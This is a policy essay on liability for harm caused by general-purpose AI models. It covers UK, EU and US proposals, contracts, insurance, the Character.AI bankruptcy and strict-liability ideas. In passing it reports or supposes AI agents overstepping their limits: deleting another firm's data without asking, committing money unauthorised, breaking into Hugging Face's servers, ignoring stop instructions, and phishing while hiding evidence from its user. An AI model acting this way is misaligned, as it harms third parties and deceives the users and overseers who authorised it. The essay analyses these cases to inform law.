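Britain's best-developed argument against new rules comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts. In a non-binding legal statement of July 2026, the taskforce considered how English law would treat harm that nobody caused deliberately. It concluded that existing law can generally deal with such harm, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

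An AI system has no legal personality, so a person or company must be responsible for what it does. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes about who that is. Clyde & Co gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system badly underestimates demand at Christmas. The retailer's claim would depend largely on what its supplier had promised. The supplier might then claim against the model's developer under a different contract.

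Negligence would cover people outside these contracts, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a mistaken AI diagnosis. Courts would probably ask whether the companies had tested the system, built in safeguards and monitored the risks. As under any negligence rule, a developer would gain little from alignment work that a court cannot evaluate.

Product liability is the weakest part of the British position. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and the taskforce thinks that standalone software will often fall outside it. A fridge with AI inside could therefore count as a defective product, but a phone app with the same AI probably could not. If Marta, who had a stroke after her health app misread her heartbeat, lived in London, she would probably have to prove that a company had been careless, which the EU's directive would not require.

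Contracts can also move the cost of harm away from the company best placed to prevent it. A developer might exclude its own liability and require the firms that build on its model to do the testing. Those firms may be too small to pay for a serious accident and may know little about how the developer trained the model. An English court might find a company responsible, and the developer might still have too little reason to make its model safer.

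Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues against special liability rules for AI in the United States. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he says the law should address the harm, whatever tool caused it. A job candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm.

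Lyons thinks Colorado's rules on automated decisions will discourage companies from using AI even where it would be fairer than people. He adds that start-ups, unlike large companies, often cannot afford the audits and lawyers such rules require. He prefers Utah's approach, under which a company cannot excuse a breach of consumer law by blaming its AI.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill (Ball, 2025), would also rely on the common law. It would add transparency rules for the most advanced systems and a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state regulation.

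Lyons's principle works well for discrimination, because the law already recognises the injury, but less well for hacking. A company suffers the same harm whether a person or an AI agent breaks in and steals its files, but current law may provide a remedy only when the intruder is a person. Treating the two harms alike would require changing the law. Lyons partly allows for this, since he accepts that AI may expose gaps in existing protection.

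His principle also supports parts of the AI LEAD Act. A person injured by a defective drill can often sue without proving that the manufacturer was careless, so someone injured by defective software could reasonably expect the same. His concern about start-ups is harder to answer, although a rule covering only developers of the most advanced models would exempt most of them.

In a submission to the Senate, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that existing law would handle some AI harms well, but expected it to do too little to deter malicious misuse. Criminals often cannot pay damages, and a court may decide that a criminal's deliberate act makes the developer's carelessness too remote a cause of the harm. The developer then has little financial reason to prevent the misuse, even if a simple safeguard would stop it. The institute also warned that courts might adapt slowly because they can decide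 only the cases before them.

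## Can sector rules reach the maker of a general-purpose model?

Sector rules usually make someone close to the accident pay, such as a hospital, a motor insurer or the operator of a reactor. The developer of a general-purpose model is further away, and bears the cost only if someone brings a claim against it under general law or if accidents change what customers will pay for its model.

Suppose three businesses in Britain use products built on the same model, which has one dangerous flaw. When information is missing, the model guesses and carries on.

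### One flaw, three accidents

A hospital uses a diagnostic tool built on the model. A scan arrives with several images missing, the tool reports no blood clot, and the doctor sends the patient home, where she collapses. She can bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the hospital, and she should win if a competent doctor would have noticed that the scan was incomplete. If a competent doctor would have trusted the tool, she will probably lose and have to sue the firm that built the tool.

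A driverless delivery van uses the model to interpret images from its cameras. One camera cuts out, the software continues to treat the road as clear, and the van hits a cyclist. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the van's insurer pays the cyclist and can then claim against the van's manufacturer or the developer.

An accountancy firm asks an office agent built on the model to free up space on a rented server. Some folders don't show who owns them. The agent treats them as the accountants' and deletes them, but they hold the orders of an online shop that rents space on the same server. The shop loses months of sales. It has no contract with the accountants, the agent's seller or the developer.

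| Use | Who pays first | What the victim must prove | How the cost could reach the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | Hospital | Careless treatment | Hospital or toolmaker claims against it |
| Delivery van | Motor insurer | The van caused the crash while driving itself | Insurer claims against it |
| Office agent | No designated party | A company's carelessness and a loss that the law compensates | Shop sues it directly |

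No sector's rules cover the third accident. Rules on accountants' negligence mainly protect clients and others who rely on the accountants' work, and the shop was in neither group. It would have to sue under general negligence law, and English courts seldom make a defendant compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. Courts might also disagree about whether deleted files count as damaged property. Even a law against hacking by AI agents might not help the shop, because this agent had a valid password.

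A horizontal law might not help either. The EU's Product Liability Directive, for example, would not cover the shop if it were a company. To cover the third accident, a law must apply to every industry and also cover the type of loss and the type of victim involved.

Agents have already caused trouble of this sort. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would have courts use an agent's log to find where it departed from what its user had authorised. The accountants had authorised the agent to clear out their own files. If the log showed that it deleted unlabelled folders without asking, responsibility would shift towards the companies that designed it.

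This test would work in any industry, as does AB 316, a California law that Yao also discusses. The law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence.

### Gaps between sectors

Legislators could write a special rule for office agents, but another use outside the existing categories would soon appear. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that sector-specific liability would not suit general-purpose systems well (openparliament.ca). He said the same system that helps discover a drug can also hack into computers. He thought developers should bear some liability but did not expect this to stop companies racing towards superintelligence.

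Sector rules also lead to disputes about where one sector ends. Suppose the hospital uses the office agent to manage appointments, and the agent deletes a cancer patient's referral. In an American state that caps damages only for malpractice, the hospital would argue that the deletion was part of medical treatment, and the patient would argue that it was a clerical error. They could spend a year on that question before anyone examined why the agent deleted the referral.

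The strongest reason for a horizontal rule is that the developer may be the only company able to fix a shared flaw cheaply. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the model, and the flaw causes an average of $50,000 of harm a year at each. The developer could retrain the model once for $5 million, or each business could add its own safeguard for $80,000 a year. If sector rules make each business pay for its own accidents, none will buy the safeguard, because it costs more than the damages it would prevent. The developer owes no damages, so liability gives it no reason to retrain the model. The flaw continues to cause $50 million of harm a year, although every victim receives compensation.

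The businesses could fund the retraining by paying $5,000 each, but each would prefer the others to pay. The developer might solve this by charging more for a safer model, if its customers could tell that it was safer.

Customers are better placed to take some precautions. The hospital can check whether a scan is complete, and the van's manufacturer can fit a spare camera. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers generally have more expertise and money, while the companies that build and use the products know more about the setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, even though they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

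A rule that exempts either side will therefore leave some cheap precautions untaken. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this conclusion from Shavell's work and objects that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for each part of an AI system. For the three accidents, this implies that the developer should bear some, but not necessarily all, of the cost.

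### What sector rules do better

Courts already have standards for judging doctors and drivers. Other doctors can testify about what a competent colleague would have done with an incomplete scan, and British law compares a self-driving van with a careful and competent human driver. Nobody has yet settled what a careful AI agent doing office work should do with an unlabelled folder. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would include checking the limits of a task and keeping a log, but courts would need many cases to make it precise.

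Sector regulators can also examine one use in detail. A vehicle authority can ask what happens when a camera fails at 30 miles an hour, and a medical regulator can ask how often a tool misses clots. An authority responsible for the whole model would have to choose which of the model's thousands of uses to examine. Insurance is also easier to arrange within a sector, because motor insurers can compare the van with other vehicles and hospitals already have ways to pay claims.

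*The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) gives another reason to regulate by use. If only one of a model's 1,000 applications is high-risk, strict liability for the whole model could be prohibitively expensive for its developer. It would also be unfair, because makers of narrow models for the other 999 applications would face lighter rules. Hacker would therefore apply high-risk liability to a general-purpose model only where someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

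In those uses, the victim could recover the full amount from either the developer or the business using the system. The two would agree in advance which of them handled each legal duty. For example, if the developer had promised a hospital that it would check the training data and failed to do so, the hospital could pay the injured patient and then recover the money from the developer.

Hacker also separates uses that should never hurt anyone from uses that disappoint some people even when the system works perfectly. Diagnosis and driving belong to the first group and would carry strict liability. Hiring and credit scoring belong to the second, because some applicants have to be turned down. For these uses, the law would presume fault, but the company could rebut that presumption by showing that its system worked properly. Most other uses, probably including the office agent, would also carry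 a rebuttable presumption.

One law would cover every use and its strictness would depend on the use, so this is less of a sector regime than it seems. It would reach the developer in all three accidents. Its weakness is that it assumes the use determines the danger. That assumption was more convincing in 2022, when most general-purpose models only produced text or images, than it is for agents that can act on other people's computers. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face's servers was still in testing, so it had no commercial use to classify. Hacker's 2024 study for the European Parliament partly addressed this problem by giving general-purpose models their own category.

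The shared flaw can also do a lot of harm across the 999 ordinary applications, even if each accident is small. A presumption of fault would give the developer some reason to fix it, but only if the victims thought it worth suing.

### How contracts move the cost

A developer can use contracts to pass much of its liability to customers. In a waiver, the customer promises not to claim against the developer. An indemnity goes further by requiring the customer to repay damages that the developer owes to other people.

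Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, warns in an article for the think tank CEPA that a start-up adapting a model may have to accept liability for whatever the adapted version does. He wants the law to restrict unfair contract clauses and make developers accept liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* is less concerned, because developers and deployers are usually both companies and can negotiate over who bears the risk. It gives the example of Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. A software firm with ten employees has much less bargaining power than Microsoft and may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

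Neither kind of clause binds a victim who never signed the contract. The online shop could still sue the developer, which would then use its indemnity to seek repayment from the agent's seller. The developer can recover only what the seller is able to pay, so if the developer owes the shop $1 million and the seller has $200,000, the developer bears the other $800,000.

Joint liability can change how much the shop recovers. Suppose a court assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and the rest to the seller and the accountants. Under joint liability, the shop can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. Under proportionate liability, the developer owes $300,000, and the shop loses whatever the others cannot pay. Joint liability therefore adds the most pressure on developers whose customers are too small to pay for the harm. Those developers would have a reason to vet the firms they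 supply, but they might also refuse to supply small firms at all.

A right of recourse lets a company that has paid a victim recover money from others who were responsible. A hospital that pays the patient could use this right against the developer, unless the hospital had signed a waiver. Even without a waiver, it would have to prove what the developer did wrong. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how difficult this is when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. The paper points to American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which, it says, each contributor owes a share unless it proves otherwise. The paper proposes reducing the developer's liability if a customer had removed the model's safeguards.

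Better records would also help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its behaviour, so that liability for a failure can fall on whoever had control. It calls California's lawsuit against OpenAI a test of how well existing law can hold the companies behind these layers responsible.

### How liability affects spending along the chain

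A developer that must pay for accidents can pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices, without any special clause. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes how this affects safety spending.

In the model, one developer supplies several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much training to add with its own data, and competes for customers. At first, only the firms pay for accidents.

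Each firm adds enough training to reach the level of safety that is most profitable for it. If the developer does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls. The developer's work benefits all its customers, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may do less than the firms would collectively be willing to fund. This is the problem the 1,000 businesses faced. But competition generally leads the firms themselves to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals.

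Tsoy then makes the developer liable too. Prices in the model use a scale on which nobody would pay more than 1 for the product. Let *a* be the cost of each sale that no safety training can remove, *w* the cost of running the model, and *b* the part of accident costs that training can reduce. When the firms pay the developer according to use, investment in safety rises and falls with

(1 − *a* − *w*) × *b*.

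New liability for the developer adds an unavoidable cost, *a*ₚ, and a reducible one, *b*ₚ. Investment then depends on

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ).

The second bracket grows because safety training now saves more money. The first shrinks because the product costs more to provide, so the firms sell less and everyone earns less. Tsoy describes this as limiting the firms' ability to invest.

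Suppose *a* + *w* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.04, so the result is 0.024. If the new liability mostly covers accidents that training can prevent, with *a*ₚ at 0.01 and *b*ₚ at 0.02, the result rises to about 0.035. If it mostly covers accidents that training cannot prevent, with *a*ₚ at 0.1 and *b*ₚ at 0.002, the result falls to 0.021, and developers would spend less on safety even though they paid more in damages. Very heavy costs could also drive the developer out of the market, much as lawsuits led DuPont to stop supplying implant makers.

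If the law instead moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fee by enough to compensate, and investment stays the same. This suggests that, of the three accidents, adding the developer as a defendant would change the least for the van, because an insurer already pays the cyclist, and the most for the office agent, where perhaps nobody pays. Closing the gaps between sectors may therefore matter more than deciding who pays first within them.

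That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that firms know how safe the developer has made its product and that they can all pay for their accidents. If a start-up would go bankrupt instead of paying, the unpaid damages don't affect how much it will offer for an AI model. Making a solvent developer liable would then increase the total damages that companies pay. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and studies only errors that more training data can steadily reduce.

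### Colorado divides the fault

On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must finish the necessary rules by the same date, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

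The law would not cover any of the three accidents as described. It could apply if the hospital used the model to help decide which patients saw a specialist, and the model unlawfully ranked women lower. If a woman proved a loss of $100,000 and the court found the developer 40% at fault, the developer would owe her $40,000 and the hospital $60,000. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the law creates no joint liability beyond what already exists, so if the hospital were bankrupt, she might never receive its $60,000.

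A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. This limit is sensible for a program sold to screen job applicants, but it fits a general-purpose model less well because the developer may intend thousands of uses without having any particular one in mind. Many developers will exclude medical decisions in their terms of service if courts accept that as a limit on the intended purpose.

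The law does void indemnity clauses that would protect a company from liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision, so the developer could not pass its $40,000 bill on to the hospital. The developer could still raise its prices, but a careless developer would then have to charge more than a careful one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability rules may lead companies to keep assessing risks, although the new law drops that requirement.

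Colorado's law applies across industries but has special provisions for health organisations, insurers, lenders, schools and federally regulated medical devices (Holland & Knight, 2026). A hospital and a bank using the same model may therefore still face different rules.

### Whom would a jury blame?

Dividing damages by fault requires someone to decide whose fault the accident was. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how 199 Americans would do this in an online experiment in November 2026. Each participant read about two of four accidents and divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

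One of the accidents closely resembles the one on the shared server. A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbouring shop's data without asking, causing a $100,000 loss. The shop owner had ignored two emails recommending backups. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they assigned the shop owner 41% of the fault on average.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both their accidents, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system at least once. The AI received some blame in 97 sets of answers, and in 71 of these (73%) some of its share later moved to the victim, the user or both. Participants may only have scaled up everyone's share to reach 100%. After allowing for that, the researchers still found that extra blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27%).

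One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant's second answer assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the company had taken on the AI's original share, it would have been 55% at fault. Under proportionate liability for a $100,000 loss, the company would owe $30,000 based on the second answer, instead of $55,000.

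The experiment had no comparison group that could still blame the AI when answering a second time, so some people may have changed their minds for other reasons. The participants all had degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and discuss the case.

In the last stage, the researchers explained how fault would affect payment, and a calculator showed the amounts. Some participants learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as joint liability, under which a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed. These participants moved their answers across a threshold that changed who paid in only 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only about proportionate rules. Overall, the threshold rules made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely.

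The researchers conclude that joint liability would be unlikely to make jurors find fault where there is none, and they recommend it for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Joint liability would protect the shop if jurors blamed a restaurant owner who could not pay, but not if they blamed the shop itself.

In all four accidents, the same company developed and deployed the AI system. The experiment therefore does not show how jurors would divide fault between a model's developer and a smaller firm that built a product on it, which is the division Colorado's law requires.

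## What if the harm is more than a developer can pay?

A fault in a general-purpose model could cause more damage than its developer can pay for. A horizontal regime can make the developer liable for all of it, but victims cannot recover more than the company has. A sector rule can direct the claim to someone else, but that defendant may have even less money than the developer, and only a few industries have a compensation fund. Under either design, the developer has less reason to take care because it cannot lose more than it has, which is known as the judgment-proof effect.

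Sometimes victims have nobody to sue, because the company closed before the injury came to light or is out of reach abroad. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. A patient who gets bad advice can probably sue the firm, but the law has not settled whether the American developer owes anything. In the worst case, a disaster kills the people who would have sued, so the threat of damages is no deterrent.

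### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or shown their children sexual content. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the company's two founders, agreed in principle to settle several cases without disclosing the terms. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent, puts the number at five, including Garcia's.

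The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced another suit in August, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The company reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and its debts exceeded $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs but said that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never rose above $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company in that position does not expect to exist in three years, so it has little reason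 to fear a verdict that far away.

The bankruptcy auction drew bids worth a little over $52 million. The winning bidder for the app and its models offered more than $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

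It is too early to know whether injured users will be paid. The first court filings did not address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits, but the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the request). If the judge agrees, someone hurt by the old chatbots would probably have to claim a share of the sale money instead of pursuing the new owner. That money usually goes first to secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

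The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which could easily pay. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's founders as well as the company. Suing others along with the developer can reach someone with money when the developer may have none, but this depends on the facts of each case, and most start-ups have no company like Google behind them.

Bankruptcy also puts the company's safety measures in doubt. Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general has pointed out that this restriction is voluntary and a buyer could drop it. The states want any buyer to check users' ages properly and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists, which are the kind of requirements a regulator sets. A buyer that takes over the business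 without its old debts still has to worry about new claims, but it doesn't learn from having to pay past ones.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If a potential harm is too large for a developer to pay for, courts could collect some of the money before it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed that they add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of an uninsurable one.

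Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases an agent that sometimes ignores instructions to stop. This flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer can lose only $10 billion, so it expects to pay $100 million and ignores the other $900 million. Suppose the flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident first, such as wiping a company's servers at a cost of $10 million. If a court added $4.5 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay another $900 million (20% of $4.5 billion). Its expected liability would then roughly equal the expected harm, which would give it about the right incentive to fix the flaw before release.

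This calculation depends on minor accidents being common. If the chance of one were 5%, the punitive award would have to be $18 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Whatever the developer does to prevent minor accidents must also make the disaster less likely. A developer could train its agent never to delete servers and so avoid the punitive damages, but leave the disaster as likely as before.

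American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and this award would be 450 times. In 1993 the Court did uphold an award of 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded, but that defendant had acted in bad faith.

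The most serious objection is that a court would have to estimate the 1%. Weil values liability partly because courts measure real injuries, but punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen would not have this advantage. A judge or jury would have to choose between experts who put the risk at one in a hundred and experts who put it at one in a million, and the first estimate would produce an award ten thousand times larger than the second.

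The proposal would also make near misses very expensive to admit. The developer in the example could save billions of dollars by settling quietly with the owner of the servers, so the proposal would work much better alongside a duty to report incidents.

### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance adds an insurer that can pay for the harm. Without insurance, the developer in the earlier example, with $400 million in assets and a possible $1 billion accident, would spend nothing on safety. If the law required it to insure for the full $1 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected harm, the premium would be $50 million if the developer spent nothing on safety and $15 million if it spent $20 million. The developer would spend the $20 million, because each increase up to that amount would save more in premiums than it cost.

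This requires an insurer that can tell a careful developer from a careless one. An insurer can ask for test results, but it is no better able than a court to judge whether a developer's alignment research is any good. If the premium is the same either way, the developer has no reason to pay for the research. Compulsory insurance would then ensure that victims were paid without making the model safer.

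Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover. They price ordinary risks from long records of separate accidents, but a flaw in a general-purpose model could produce thousands of claims on the same day from policyholders in unrelated industries. If no insurer offers a policy, an insurance requirement becomes a ban on releasing the model. Some supporters would accept that because they think nobody should release a model too dangerous to insure. But insurers also refuse risks just because they are new, so the requirement would let cautious insurers decide which models the public may use.

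Insurers have been moving both to exclude AI losses and to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy. Tran reports that major insurers have also been piloting policies that cover losses from chatbots' false statements.

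The exclusions matter more to deployers than to developers. A software firm with ten employees may assume its ordinary business policy covers a customer's injury, and learn after the accident that it does not. Victims would then have more reason to sue the developer, as patients sued DuPont after Vitek's bankruptcy. Sector rules that require insurance can prevent this, as the British rule for driverless cars does.

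Tran explains the mixed record with a scheme borrowed from Louis Pauly, which sorts risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes. Private insurers do well where they can identify the victims, measure the loss and settle quickly, as they often can when a chatbot makes a false statement. They do less well with nuclear accidents, whose effects last for decades, and worse with financial crises or slow environmental damage. Most industries produce only one or two of these kinds of harm. General-purpose AI could produce all four, so an insurance market's success with everyday errors would be weak evidence that it could handle a catastrophe.

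### Sharing the bill

Developers could instead insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute after a serious accident at any plant, and a similar pool could collect from every company training the most advanced models. No one would need to predict the risk, because the companies would pay only once the damage was known.

A pool can weaken each member's incentive to take care. If five developers split every loss equally, a developer that spends $10 million to reduce expected harm by $20 million saves only $4 million itself, so it won't spend the money. But the other four would together pay $800 million towards a billion-dollar accident caused by the fifth, which gives them a strong interest in monitoring it. American reactor owners began monitoring each other after the Three Mile Island accident, setting up an institute in 1979 that inspects its members' plants.

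AI developers would find it harder than reactor owners to run a shared liability pool. Reactor owners rarely compete for the same customers, and they run similar machines. Companies racing to release better models would hesitate to let rivals examine their training methods. A pool could use independent inspectors and charge riskier members more, but it would then need to measure safety, which insurers are unable to do. It would also have to decide who belongs, and it could not collect from a developer that gives away its model and then dissolves.

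The state could pay the rest, acting as insurer of last resort. Governments already do this for some nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. Tran objects that vaccines and energy benefit the whole public, which helps justify spending public money on their accidents, while the case is weaker for a private technology whose profits go to its owners. If the state covered only its own residents, people hurt by the same model elsewhere would get nothing from it.

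How a government guarantee affects safety depends mostly on its terms. If a developer has $400 million, a public fund that pays only for harm above that sum would compensate victims and leave the developer's incentive to be careful largely unchanged, while a fund that paid from the first dollar would remove that incentive. The government could also charge a fee based on risk or require inspections in return for the guarantee, and it could refuse the guarantee to a company that would not cooperate. None of the private remedies comes with that power, although governments have often set such fees too low.

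### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

All these remedies depend on identifying the developers that could cause a catastrophe. Capability-based regimes are meant to do this by covering only the dangerous models. A list of industries wouldn't identify these developers, because the same model is used in every industry, and a rule for all AI would also cover makers of spam filters.

American courts have a category for activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in it alongside blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. Developers report that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro reasons that if some risk remains after every reasonable precaution, whoever runs the model should pay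 for the harm regardless of what precautions they took.

His main example is OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. According to reports he cites, the company took nearly a week to realise that its own system was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. The delay helps his case less than he suggests, because a company that loses track of its agent for a week looks careless, and a victim might well win under ordinary negligence law. Ultrahazardous liability would matter more if the developer had watched its agent closely and still failed to stop it.

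Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical harm, while a hacked company usually loses data and money. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital or a power station would fit the doctrine better. He would also make the company hosting the model and the person using it each liable for the full damage. That would improve the chance that someone can pay, since hosting companies tend to be large. But outside testers are users too, so a small safety institute that runs a dangerous model to study it could owe far more than it has if the model escaped.

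Sam Altman has suggested a liability act for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. One practical advantage is that after an attack, the victim would hardly need to prove that the model could hack, because the attack would have shown it. However, a developer has to know before an attack whether the act applies to it, and a company that would rather not know could test less thoroughly. Because the act would cover only one capability, it would also leave out a model that helps someone make a toxin.

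A bill in Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358, avoids measuring capability by looking at what the AI did. Weil, who helped design it, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence from the user. Under current law the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill they would have to prove two things:

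- the agent's conduct would have been a civil wrong if a person had done it
- neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it

The developer would then be liable. Some civil wrongs require intent, so the bill lets a court presume that the agent had the state of mind the court would infer if a person had behaved similarly. The developer could rebut this presumption.

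The rule would work in every industry without requiring a court to decide how powerful a model was. It is narrower than ultrahazardous liability, because a victim who cannot show a wrong of this kind gets nothing. Neither rule increases what a developer can pay. Strict liability would increase what victims of a catastrophe are owed, but they would still need insurance or a fund to collect it.

### Illinois and the shield for mass harm

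An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would use a similar threshold to reduce liability for "critical harms", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer would escape liability for such harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The protection would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

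OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach focused on serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law.

There is an argument for limiting liability for harms this large. No developer can insure fully against a disaster, and the fear of one might keep a useful model off the market. Giving up damages that a company could never pay also reduces safety only slightly.

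The shield goes much further than that. It would remove all liability for ordinary carelessness, including the part a developer could easily pay. A careless developer would be liable to everyone seriously injured in an accident if there were 99 of them, but might be liable to no one if there were 100. A large company could pay for a billion-dollar accident, so the bill would remove a real reason for it to spend on safety.

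The earlier American bargains over nuclear power and vaccines at least gave victims a fund and required approval before use. This bill requires only published reports. These might reveal a danger to outsiders, who could press the company to act. But a developer that described a risk frankly and released the model anyway would give plaintiffs evidence of recklessness, so its lawyers would prefer a vague report.

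The $100 million threshold is a poor guide to danger too. A start-up that trained a model for $20 million would not be protected from liability if its model caused the same disaster. OpenAI's later federal plan, by contrast, allowed liability for severe harms.

### Open models and small firms

Strict liability is gaining support as a way to control the most advanced models. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that it could limit open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

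Unlike developers that sell access to their models, those that publish them for anyone to download cannot withdraw a faulty copy or see how people use it, and they collect no fee that could cover the expected damages. If both kinds of developer were strictly liable for every misuse, publishing would rarely make sense, and researchers and small firms that depend on free models would lose access to them.

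The same facts can support liability. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the publisher can never repair it, so the decision to publish is the last chance to prevent the harm. Altman has blamed powerful open models for "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". His company mainly sells access to closed models, so he has an interest in the question, but the danger he describes is real.

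A publisher's liability depends largely on how the rule treats deliberate misuse. Under the Rhode Island bill, the publisher would not be liable if a criminal downloaded its model and used it to steal, because the criminal intended the harm. It would be liable if the model committed fraud that nobody intended. Porcaro's proposal would put the cost on whoever hosts or uses the model, which might spare the publisher entirely. Both would protect open development fairly well, but they would leave the victims of a penniless criminal with nobody to collect from, and the publisher with no financial reason to ask what criminals might do with its model.

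Character.AI shows why both sides of this argument have merit. To save money, it switched from developing its own models to adapting open ones. A future user injured by a chatbot built this way might want to sue the publisher of the underlying model, perhaps the only solvent company involved. But that publisher may have earned nothing from the chatbot and known nothing about its teenage users.

Kahn's second warning is that a developer that must pay for accidents in products other firms build on its model may prefer to build those products itself, so that it can control them. Small software firms would then lose both their supplier and their market. The developer could instead charge riskier customers more or require them to buy insurance, but the smallest firms would still find those terms hard to meet.

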